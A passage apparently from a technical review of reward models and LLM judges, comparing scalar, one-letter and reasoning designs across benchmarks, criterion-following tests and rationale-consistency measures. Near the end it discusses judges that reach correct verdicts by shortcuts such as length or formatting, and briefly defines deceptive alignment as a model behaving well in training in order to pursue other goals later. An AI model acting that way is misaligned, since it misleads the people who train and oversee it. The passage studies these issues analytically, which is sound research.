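| One letter, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The scalar models were ahead by 2.5 to 3 points on familiar data, but the one-letter models were ahead by about 6 on RewardBench. The one-letter models led on all four parts of RewardBench at both sizes, so the difference does not come from a single subject. It also cannot come from written reasoning, because these models answer with only one letter.

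It cannot come from the loss function either, as a result in the same paper makes clear. Let Z_a and Z_b be the raw scores that the network gives to the letters A and B before it converts them into probabilities, and let d = Z_a − Z_b. If the model can answer only A or B, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When A wins the comparison, the usual training loss for a language model is −ln P(A). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with d as the score difference, so a one-letter model and a scalar model already minimise the same function.

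The researchers then add label smoothing, a common way to keep a model from becoming overconfident. Instead of pushing P(A) towards 1, training aims for 1 − ε, where ε is a small number:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln P(A) − ε ln P(B)

Since P(B) equals e^(−d) × P(A), its logarithm is ln P(A) − d. Substituting this gives

loss = −ln P(A) + εd

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the winner's lead. With ε at 0.1, the loss is 0.41 when the lead is 1, falls to 0.33 at 2.2, where P(A) is 0.9, and rises to 0.35 at 3. A model can no longer reduce the loss by widening the winner's lead on pairs it already ranks confidently. Verhoeven and colleagues suspected that this widening caused needless memorisation in scalar models.

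This derivation doesn't require the model to output text, so a developer could add the same penalty to a scalar model. Smoothing also doesn't explain the differences between the models in the table, because the one-letter models there did not use it. In the full GRAM method at 3B, smoothing raised the RewardBench score only from 82.1 to 83.6.

The two designs calculate d differently. A scalar model scores each response separately, then subtracts one score from the other. A one-letter model processes both responses together, so d can reflect, for instance, a disagreement between two solutions at the fourth step. The one-letter model also keeps the pretrained output layer. The researchers offer a different explanation, arguing that reading an instruction and two responses in one text makes the task harder and noisier and so reduces overfitting, but they did not test this separately.

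Another of their comparisons suggests that a network loses some of what it had already learned when it is trained as a scalar model. The researchers trained some scalar models to keep generating text while they learned to score. At 8B, this raised accuracy from 69.3 to 72.7 per cent on familiar data and from 74.1 to 77.4 per cent on RewardBench, closing more than half of the gap with the one-letter model. At 3B, it lowered accuracy on all three tests.

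The full GRAM method adds an earlier training stage, without preference labels, that teaches the model to write both responses to a prompt. The 8B model scored 85.1 per cent on RewardBench, and leaving out this stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. The researchers report that a version trained only in this stage still ranked pairs comparably well. GRAM also needed fewer labels to reach similar accuracy. After training on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it ranked summaries with 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.8 per cent for a reward model trained on 92,000.

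The researchers also used the models to choose the best of up to 244 responses. A reward model trained on Unified-Feedback rated the scalar models' choices highly, but one trained on AlpacaFarm preferences rated them below the one-letter models' choices. The first result is weak evidence because that reward model shared its design and data source with the scalar models it was scoring.

*RRC* (2026) reports the same ranking advantage for a generative model over a scalar one, both built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the same labels, though most of the advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. Work on value models, which estimate from an unfinished response how well it will turn out, shows a similar pattern. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a generative value model had a slightly smaller error than a scalar one on familiar problems. The gap grew as the problems became less familiar,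 and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the generative model's error was less than half the scalar model's.

### Four designs on one small network

The most detailed comparison comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained a scalar model, a reasoning judge and two hybrids from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 43,201 prompts, each with two to eight ranked responses. The prompts came from five sources, covering general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to expose biases.

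Before training, the researchers tried to remove shortcuts from the data. They trained small networks to predict the rankings from surface features of the text, such as those used to measure readability, and discarded the 40 per cent of examples that these networks predicted best. They drew the familiar test data from what remained, so surface features should also help less than usual on those tests.

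The scalar model scored each response alone. The judge read every response to a prompt together, wrote criteria and an evaluation of each response, and scored each from 0 to 10. Its reward in training was the agreement between its ranking and the correct one.

The researchers measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0, on average, for a random one. A τ of 0.673 means about 84 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.588 means about 79 per cent are.

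| Model | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Untrained judge | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Trained judge | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Hybrid, separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid, joint objective (LatentRM) | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model beat the trained judge on all five sources of familiar data. On RM-Bench the judge led by 5.6 points overall, nearly all of it from mathematics, where it scored 90.9 per cent and the scalar model 71.1. The judge led by 3.1 points on chat and 1.4 on code, and trailed by 1.7 on safety. Mathematics made up over a third of the training data, and the scalar model ranked responses to familiar mathematics better than the judge did, with a τ of 0.606 against 0.541, but that advantage did not carry over to RM-Bench.

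Style also misled the judge less than it did the scalar model. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the judge scored 75.9 per cent and the scalar model scored 61.6 per cent. Their scores on the easy comparisons were almost the same.

On the part of PPE that has 2,500 difficult prompts with checkable answers, however, the trained judge did worse overall than the scalar model. It beat the scalar model by 9.5 points on mathematics, but scored 50.0 per cent on code, no better than guessing, and 52.3 per cent on precise instructions, where the scalar model scored 64.1. Training had lowered the judge's scores in all five subjects. A reasoning judge trained on preference rankings can therefore lose some of its ability to judge unfamiliar responses, as scalar models do.

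The hybrids' results suggest that the judge's reasoning contained useful information that its written scores did not capture. The simpler hybrid trained its judge with the same reward, but a second copy of the network, with a scalar output layer, took the responses and the reasoning as input and produced the final scores. This raised the PPE result from 64.0 to 71.9 per cent. In a separate comparison during training, a scalar output layer also ranked responses much better than written scores did when both followed the same reasoning.

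### Rewarding reasoning that helps the scorer

The second hybrid, LatentRM, changes what the reasoning is for. Like Feng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues treat it as a hidden variable between the responses and the label. One copy of the network writes the reasoning and another uses it to score the responses. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores of three responses, listed from best to worst according to the label, the model gives that ranking a probability of

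e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + e^s₃)

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response and then of the best of those left. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

The reward for a piece of reasoning is the natural logarithm of this probability, minus the average for all eight pieces sampled for the same prompt. Suppose there were only two pieces, and the scorer gave the correct ranking a probability of 0.49 after reading the first and 0.20 after reading the second. The logarithms are −0.71 and −1.61, and their average is −1.16, so the first piece gets a reward of +0.45 and the second −0.45. Training then makes the first piece more probable and the second less. It also teaches the scorer to give the correct ranking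 a higher probability.

Under this method, two judgements that lead to the same correct ranking can earn different rewards if one makes the scorer more confident, whereas GRPO on verdicts alone would reward them equally. Training therefore extracts more information from the same label.

A common way to train such a model is to add another network that sees the correct ranking and writes reasoning to fit it. Lee and colleagues decided against this, partly because that network might learn to invent a justification for any label. After-the-fact rationales failed in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, which gives some support to that concern.

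LatentRM had the best average on every test in the table, but its lead over the simpler hybrid was only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 6-to-7-point gaps between the hybrids and the scalar model.

To test whether the ranking results held up in training, the researchers trained a policy with each reward model for 100 steps and had another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, compare the policies' responses. After a correction for length, the LatentRM policy beat the scalar model's policy 58.5 per cent of the time and the starting policy 56.9 per cent of the time, so training with the scalar model may have made the policy slightly worse. The LatentRM policy beat the policies trained with the reasoning judge and the simpler hybrid 51.5 and 52.0 per cent of the time, respectively,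 but with about 1,000 prompts, neither result is clearly different from a draw.

### Creative writing

A judge that can work through a problem before deciding has an advantage in mathematics, but creative writing has no answer to work out. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a creative writing benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry to advertising. Trained annotators scored each response for creativity, style and emotional effect. To try to isolate these qualities, the researchers removed responses with factual or grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length.

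Reported accuracy was 52.7 per cent for scalar models, 53.9 for prompted judges and 81.8 for generative reward models that reason. These figures are not comparable, because the first is an average over four models and both languages, the second covers 14 judges, and the third is the English score of one model, the version of RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5-7B.

The other two reasoning models tested were versions of RM-R1 built on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.8 per cent in English and 50.3 in Chinese, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored about 62.5 in both. The average for all three reasoning models over both languages is 64.6 per cent, which would reduce the reported gap from 29 points to 12. The best scalar model, built on Mistral 7B, scored 62.6 per cent in English, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1.

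The scalar results also probably contain an error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the same English average. Some of the large differences between genres are based on very few pairs. For example, scores of 18.2 and 81.8 per cent on Chinese poetry match two and nine correct answers out of 11.

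Reasoning made no consistent difference among the prompted judges. OpenAI's o3, on a high reasoning setting, scored 48.1 per cent in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored 68.7. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. This finding conflicts with their conclusion that judging creative work may require intermediate reasoning.

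Another possible reason the strongest RM-R1 model did well is that, unlike the DeepSeek-based versions, it was first trained to imitate judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Similar imitation produced most of RM-R1's gain on RMB. The writing benchmark cannot confirm this explanation, because the models also had different starting points and the scalar models were trained on entirely different data.

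### What leaderboards leave out

Published rankings usually compare finished models that differ in training data and base model. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a table for its branch-and-rethink judge, which picks a few criteria from a list of nine, notes possible flaws in each response, then rereads the responses with those flaws in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2 per cent across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model in the table.

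The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The best scalar model, INF-ORM, led on RewardBench with 95.1 per cent but scored only 70.9 on RM-Bench, where the branch-and-rethink judge scored 85.9. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model beat Eurus-RM-7B by 11 points on RewardBench and lost to it by 8 on RMB. A reasoning judge, JudgeLRM-7B, has the lowest average in the table, 64.3 per cent. Reasoning judges span a range of 20 points, so how good the design appears depends heavily on which ones are listed.

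The base model also matters. Jiao and colleagues built their judge on Qwen3, and no scalar model in their main table uses it. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.0 per cent on RM-Bench, 15 points above an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B scored 82.6, 2.4 points below the judge, and it scored higher than the judge on RewardBench. That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because Skywork-V2 learned from 26 million curated pairs.

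INF-ORM scores 70.9 per cent on RM-Bench in Jiao and colleagues' table but 75.4 per cent in the Skywork-V2 paper. A lead of four or five points between models tested by different researchers may therefore reflect differences in testing procedure.

Rankings can also change when the test pairs do. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, held a contest among ten reward models that output scores. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks to reduce the chance that the models had seen them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two reward models A and B, they looked for the pairs of responses with the largest values of

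|(A's score difference) − (B's score difference)|

If A prefers the first response by 0.8 and B prefers the second by 0.1, the value is 0.9. For each of the 45 possible match-ups, the researchers took the ten cases with the largest values, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better in each case.

The models ranked very differently than on RewardBench 2. The Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 84.1 per cent on that benchmark, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9 per cent of its disputed pairs. The older Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B came first, with 91.6 per cent agreement. The ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and responses. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 per cent of the time.

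This is a reason for caution about the Skywork-V2 results, but the contest is itself biased. In the example, A gives the two responses very different scores, while B scores them almost equally. A reward model whose rescaled scores lie close together, perhaps because of a few extreme values, will mostly face pairs that its opponent scores far apart, and is likely to lose many of them. Disputed pairs are also a small and unusual sample of what a reward model has to judge.

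All ten models in the comparison output scores, so it doesn't directly test whether LLM judges would do better. It does show how much the ranking can change among models that share one broad design.

### Separating the possible causes

Unlike a scalar model, a reasoning judge usually reads the responses together, writes reasons and keeps the pretrained output layer. The controlled experiments change different combinations of these features.

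| Change | Features that differ | Effect on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar to one letter, 8B (*GRAM*) | Joint reading, pretrained output layer | +5.9 on RewardBench |
| One letter to reasoning, UltraFeedback (Mahan and colleagues) | Reasoning, with voting | +3.0 on RewardBench |
| One letter to reasoning, UltraInteract (Mahan and colleagues) | Reasoning, with voting | +16.4 on RewardBench's reasoning part |
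| Scalar to simpler hybrid (Lee and colleagues) | Joint reading, reasoning | +6.0 on RM-Bench, +6.1 on PPE |
| Reasoning judge to simpler hybrid (Lee and colleagues) | Scalar output layer in place of written scores | +0.4 on RM-Bench, +7.9 on PPE |

The pretrained output layer has the least evidence in its favour. Once reasoning was available, Lee and colleagues got better rankings from a new scalar layer than from written scores. Razin and colleagues found little difference, at least on reworded responses, between scalar models and models that read one response and answered "Yes" or "No". The main evidence for the pretrained layer is that PairRM, which reads both responses but has a new output layer, did worse on RewardBench than Mahan and colleagues' model, which answers with one letter. The type of output layer can still matter. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a layer representing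 a distribution of possible rewards did better than a standard scalar layer with the same base model and data.

If the output layer contributes little, the six-point gain in *GRAM* comes mostly from reading the responses together. That improvement would take little extra compute, since the model writes nothing. In many comparisons between scalar models and reasoning judges, what looks like a benefit of reasoning would then come from seeing both responses.

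Reasoning by itself seems to help when a verdict depends on working something out. Feng and colleagues' judge read one response at a time, so its gains over a scalar model, which were largest in mathematics, did not come from joint reading. Reasoning also helped Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models, which all read both responses and gave their verdicts as text, although stronger models had supplied some of that reasoning. Jiao and colleagues saw the effect by accident when they stopped checking the format of their judge's output during training. The judge learned to give a verdict without reasoning, and its scores fell. However, accuracy peaked at two rounds of reasoning and declined with a third and fourth.

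Lee and colleagues gave their scalar model one response at a time, but gave their hybrids the whole list and the reasoning. They did not train a scalar model that was given the whole list without reasoning, which would have shown how much the list and the reasoning each contributed.

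## Whether a reward model can follow a standard stated in words

Which of two responses is better sometimes depends on the reader, although the comparisons so far have mostly left this out. A thorough answer suits someone writing a report but annoys someone who wants a quick reply, and people also differ over how cautious or frank a response should be. A reward model trained on these people's pooled labels learns a single ranking of responses for all of them.

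Suppose 100 people compare a thorough response A with a brief response B. Eighty prefer A for its detail, and 20 prefer B because it is short. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The model predicts the 80/20 split correctly, but it scores A higher for everyone. Best-of-N selection would return A even to the 20 people who wanted B. The average loss would stay at 0.50 however many labels the developer added.

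The labels would be the same if all 100 people wanted a thorough answer and 20 chose B by mistake. More careful annotators would make fewer mistakes, but they would still disagree about length. Stating the standard in the input would solve the problem. If the input included "the reader wants detail" in the 80 comparisons A won and "the reader wants brevity" in the 20 B won, the model could score A far higher in the first case and B far higher in the second. The loss could then fall close to zero, even though each label would still record only the winner.

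### Opposite criteria for the same pair

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, looked for such conflicts in 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They chose creative and everyday requests that do not depend on technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 78.8 per cent of cases, but two annotators who reviewed a sample of 50 found both responses acceptable more than 92 per cent of the time.

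For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria, one favouring each response. The researchers tested models on every pair twice, once with each set. A model that ignores the criteria gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy on topics held back from training.

| Model | Criteria agree with the user's choice | Criteria oppose it |
|---|---|---|
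| GPT-4.1, prompted | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, reads both responses | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, scores each response alone | 78.4% | 76.0% |

The prompted judges could follow criteria in both directions, but they did worse when the criteria went against the user's choice. Jia and colleagues infer that these judges learned the crowd's average preferences in their earlier training and still partly rely on them. GPT-4.1's two scores imply that it got both directions right on between 85 and 89 per cent of pairs. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges on prompts with images, measures this directly, using 782 cases in which people ranked the same two responses differently under two criteria. A judge passes a case only if it gets both rankings right.

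GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3 to 72.1 per cent when the researchers replaced a minority of the opposing criteria with ones that favoured the other response. The trained model that reads both responses still scored 93.5 per cent.

The trained model had an advantage, however, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria in both its training data and its test data. GPT-4o had also seen both responses before writing criteria to fit one of them. A user who states a standard in advance may describe something that neither response does, or that both do equally well.

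*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with criteria written by people. It first recorded which response each judge preferred without a criterion. Judges were less accurate when the correct answer under the criterion was the other response than when it was the one they had preferred, by 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap may come from pairs that the judge misread both times.

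### The priorities judges bring with them

A judge that receives no criterion still has to weigh one quality against another. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied how 21 LLM judges do this on 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humour. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to each judge's choices, with this sum as the score difference:

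b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Each d records which response had more of one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and b allows for a general lean towards A or B.

The judges mostly agreed about the attributes, even when they chose different winners. After the researchers excluded two judges strongly affected by response order, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9 per cent when they didn't. On a question about home workouts, the 19 judges split eight to eleven over the winner, but all found response B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found response A more insightful.

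The judges' priorities differed more. With the same attribute judgements as input, all 19 judges gave positive weight to a correct final answer and a good strategy. But Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe patterns in the judges' choices, not how the judges compute those choices. Different priorities don't explain every disagreement. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64 per cent of the time.

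The datasets also follow conflicting standards. Choosing the more verbose response matched 79 per cent of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but 27 per cent in the part of PPE that tests verifiable correctness. Training a model on a mixture of such datasets, with no indication of which standard applies, creates the same problem as in the example of the 100 readers.

Cao and colleagues adapted judges to a dataset without retraining them. They kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to the dataset's pairwise labels, which raised average accuracy from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent and improved all 21 judges. They also tried naming the six most influential attributes in the judge's instructions, which left the weighting to the judge. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised accuracy from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent, while fitting weights for the same six attributes raised it to 68.6.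 Fitting weights also did better than naming the attributes for two of the other three judges in this comparison, and the two methods were almost equal for the fourth judge.

This result also favours pairwise labels. Once a judge has assessed each quality of two responses separately, a few labels can be enough to learn how much weight each quality should get. With 256 labels per dataset, fitting these weights beat fine-tuning for all four judges. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges.

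### Styles requested in the prompt

Users seldom write a list of criteria, but their requests often make clear what kind of answer they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) builds a test from 1,097 sets of four responses. In each set, language models answered the same request in four styles that differed in features such as formality, length and technicality. Each set also has four new prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

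The best response therefore changes with the prompt while the four candidates stay the same. A reward model whose scores barely depend on the prompt, like the one Mao and colleagues examined, would do badly on this test.

The best scalar model, a Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, ranked 70.0 per cent of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49.2 per cent of the time. The best prompted judge, the far larger Qwen3-235B, ranked all four responses together and scored almost the same, at 69.8 and 49.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. Neither kind of model reliably judged responses by the requested style, even though the prompt described it.

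Zhou and Li also wrote each prompt in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time. The Skywork model did so in 58.0 per cent of cases and Qwen3-235B in 16.3 per cent. At equal accuracy, this consistency is an advantage for the scalar model, since small changes of wording should not affect a reward. But consistency means little by itself, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two implicit reward models scored 55.9 and 58.8 per cent on consistency while ranking only about 55 per cent of pairs correctly.

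The results also depended on how the researchers obtained a verdict. Qwen2.5 7B ranked 43.8 per cent of pairs correctly when it gave each response a written score, but 66.8 per cent when the researchers used its token probabilities instead. The first figure is below chance, probably because equal scores counted as errors. All the judges tested were general chat models, so the results do not show how a judge trained to reason about preferences would do.

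### Putting the criterion into a scalar model

A scalar model also reads text, so a developer can add the criterion to its input. Jin and colleagues tested this on 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, each with a criterion written by a person. They trained their scalar model on 317,000 pairs, 69,000 of which came with a criterion. GPT-4o wrote each training criterion to favour one of the two responses, and three other models checked them.

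When ties were allowed as an answer, the scalar model was right 65.4 per cent of the time and the reasoning judge 60.2 per cent. The scalar model's average includes two audio tasks that the judge could not do, and on the seven tasks they shared, the scalar model averaged 64.8 per cent. The comparison is still unequal, because the judge had a different base model and trained on only 10,000 pairs.

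Training the scalar model without the 69,000 pairs that had criteria lowered its accuracy on text from 75.3 to 54.9 per cent, below the 61.4 per cent that its base model had scored as a prompted judge. A scalar model can therefore learn from pairwise labels to apply a stated criterion, but it does not learn this from ordinary pairs, even in large numbers.

### Attribute scores alongside pairwise labels

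A developer can also divide the score into parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two sets of outputs. One output gives an overall score and learns from pairwise labels. The others give separate scores for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and learn from ratings of individual responses. The training loss adds the two objectives:

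−ln P + the sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² over the attributes

The overall score and the attribute scores are computed from the same internal state, so training on the ratings can also change the overall score. With Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and 20,000 human-rated examples, the overall score's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent. The pairs also improved the attribute scores, whose average reached 79.9 per cent accuracy with Mistral 7B after joint training, compared with 66.0 after training on the ratings alone. Joint training also used more data than training on either the pairs or the ratings alone, which may account for part of the gains.

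Scoring each attribute separately makes it possible to apply different standards to the same responses. Suppose response A scores 4 for detail and 1 for brevity, while B scores 2 and 4. A reader who gives detail a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2 should get A, by 3.4 to 2.4. With the weights reversed, B scores higher, by 3.6 to 1.6. But this works only for attributes the developer chose in advance. A request for an answer that is frank but kind may not match any of them.

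Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One condition is that the attributes and the pairwise preferences agree on the whole. Even then, the average can be high when the score on the one attribute a particular reader cares about is very low.

### Words in the input or words in the output

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge built on Qwen3-8B. Given a principle, such as a preference for plain language without jargon, the judge reasons about how well several responses follow it, then scores and ranks them. The researchers trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. They also tried removing the principle and the reasoning separately.

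The full judge ranked 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly. A version that received no principles in training or testing scored 67.4 per cent, a loss of 14.5 points. When the full judge kept the principles but skipped the written reasoning during the test, it scored 73.9 per cent, a loss of 8 points. The 8-point loss may overstate the value of reasoning, because the judge was trained only to reason before answering.

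Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the criteria and both responses, then chooses between them in a single pass without writing anything. It was right about 97 per cent of the time in both directions, while the same design trained without criteria averaged 50 per cent, as it had to on this test. A reward model can therefore follow a stated standard without writing out its reasoning, at least when the criteria describe the difference between the responses fairly directly.

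Reading both responses together mattered more in that experiment. The version that scored each response alone, with the Bradley-Terry loss, was about 20 points less accurate. The researchers point out that a criterion such as "more detailed" is relative, so it is hard to score for one response alone. This fits the earlier evidence from *GRAM* that much of the apparent benefit of generative models comes from reading both responses together.

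Other standards can be applied to a single response. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted about 33,000 yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate, from people's written comments on responses. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to read one response and one principle and answer "Yes" or "No". The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They call this a scalar model, but it keeps the ordinary output layer and answers in one word.

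On 487 pairs that people had labelled for one of seven principles, this model scored 91.6 per cent, and a reasoning judge trained on the same kind of data scored 83.8. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5 without seeing the principle, which suggests that the principle and overall quality rarely conflict in this test. The principles cover faults such as errors, repetition and missing information, so the response that satisfies the principle is usually the better one overall. The test is therefore a poor guide to how a model performs when a reader's standard conflicts with the average preference.

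The reasoning judge scored higher than the one-word model on benchmarks that mainly test correctness, with 86.2 per cent to 83.6 on RM-Bench and 81.4 to 76.3 on JudgeBench. The researchers suspect that training mostly on mathematics and code teaches reasoning models to focus on correctness at the expense of qualities such as clarity. The different base models, Qwen3-32B for the judge and Llama 3.3 70B for the one-word model, could also be responsible.

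Jin and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the same prompted judges with and without written reasoning, giving them the criterion both times. Reasoning helped the weaker judges but made little difference to the stronger ones, and sometimes lowered their accuracy slightly. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from stating the standard in the input and training the model to use it. Written reasoning helped mainly when checking a response against the standard took some work.

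## Whether judges reach the right verdict for the right reason

A judge's written reasoning is useful only if it is related to the verdict, and counting correct verdicts can't show whether it is. In four papers from 2026, researchers argue that pairwise labels contain too little information to train both reasoning judges and scalar models well, because a reward for matching the label ignores the reasons. If they are right, switching from a scalar model to a judge doesn't supply the missing information, and developers need to include reasons in the training data.

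### Why a verdict is easy to guess

A judge that picks between two responses at random is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from January 2026, Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics problems, which have so many possible answers that a model rarely reaches the right one by a bad method. Because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, developers who train models on mathematics sometimes drop these questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they can't do the same with a comparison of two responses.

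Suppose half of a judge's attempts at a set of pairs contain a sound critique and reach the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, while the other half rely on length and are right 75 per cent of the time. GRPO would give the sound attempts an average advantage of about +0.28 and the others −0.28. If the attempts with bad reasoning were right only 2 per cent of the time, as they might be in mathematics, the averages would be about +0.93 and −0.93. Training on the preference labels therefore still reinforces sound critiques, but much more weakly than in the second case. Where the shortcut predicts the label better than the judge's careful attempts do, training reinforces the shortcut.

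Wang and colleagues measured how often judges are right for bad reasons, using HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators also wrote down their reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human ones. The critique was flawed in 26 per cent of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques. In mathematics, the same models almost never gave a right answer with an invalid solution.

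In one example, an LLM judge compared two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human reviewer also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called rationale consistency, roughly the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. The study, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, came out as a preprint in February 2026 and at the ACL conference that July.

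The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, divided equally between general conversation, code, science and multilingual requests. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into separate points. It kept specific faults, dropped vague remarks and merged duplicates, which left an average of 4.4 points per pair. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand.

In the test, a judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the judge's list with the human one and scores each match from 0 to 1, giving 0 to a remark that doesn't locate the fault. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The score for a pair is

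(total of the best one-to-one matches) / (number of human points)

and rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

In one pair, a user asks for advertisements for a product called "Tips", with the message "play your game in advance" and a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, and that B left out the phrase "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of these four points and o3-mini found none. One of o3-mini's reasons was that B said its advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't check whether A's were.

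Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but very different consistency. Consistency was low for all 19 models, and the best scored around 0.4.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret because each human list combines the comments of up to three people, and a judge may find real faults that none of them mentioned. The study also doesn't report what share of one annotator's points another annotator reproduces, which would be the natural comparison. The measure is therefore better for comparing judges than for deciding whether any one of them reasons well.

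Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Their results show that the judges' reasons don't match people's, but they don't show this kind of deception.

### Spurious correctness and the trained policy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure. A reference rationale explains why the preferred response is better, and a language model checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the same decisive factors. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails this check. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge picks the right response because it has bullet points, but the reference rationale is that the response is sympathetic.

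They also define a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Qwen3-14B, used as a prompted judge, was right on 74.1 per cent of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 40.0 per cent of its correct verdicts were spuriously correct. Its fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which it was right and not spuriously so, was therefore 44.5 per cent (0.741 × 0.6). RRM-32B, a judge trained with rewards for correct verdicts, had nearly the same accuracy, 74.7 per cent, but 59.0 per cent of its correct verdicts were spurious, which gave it a fidelity score of 30.6 per cent.

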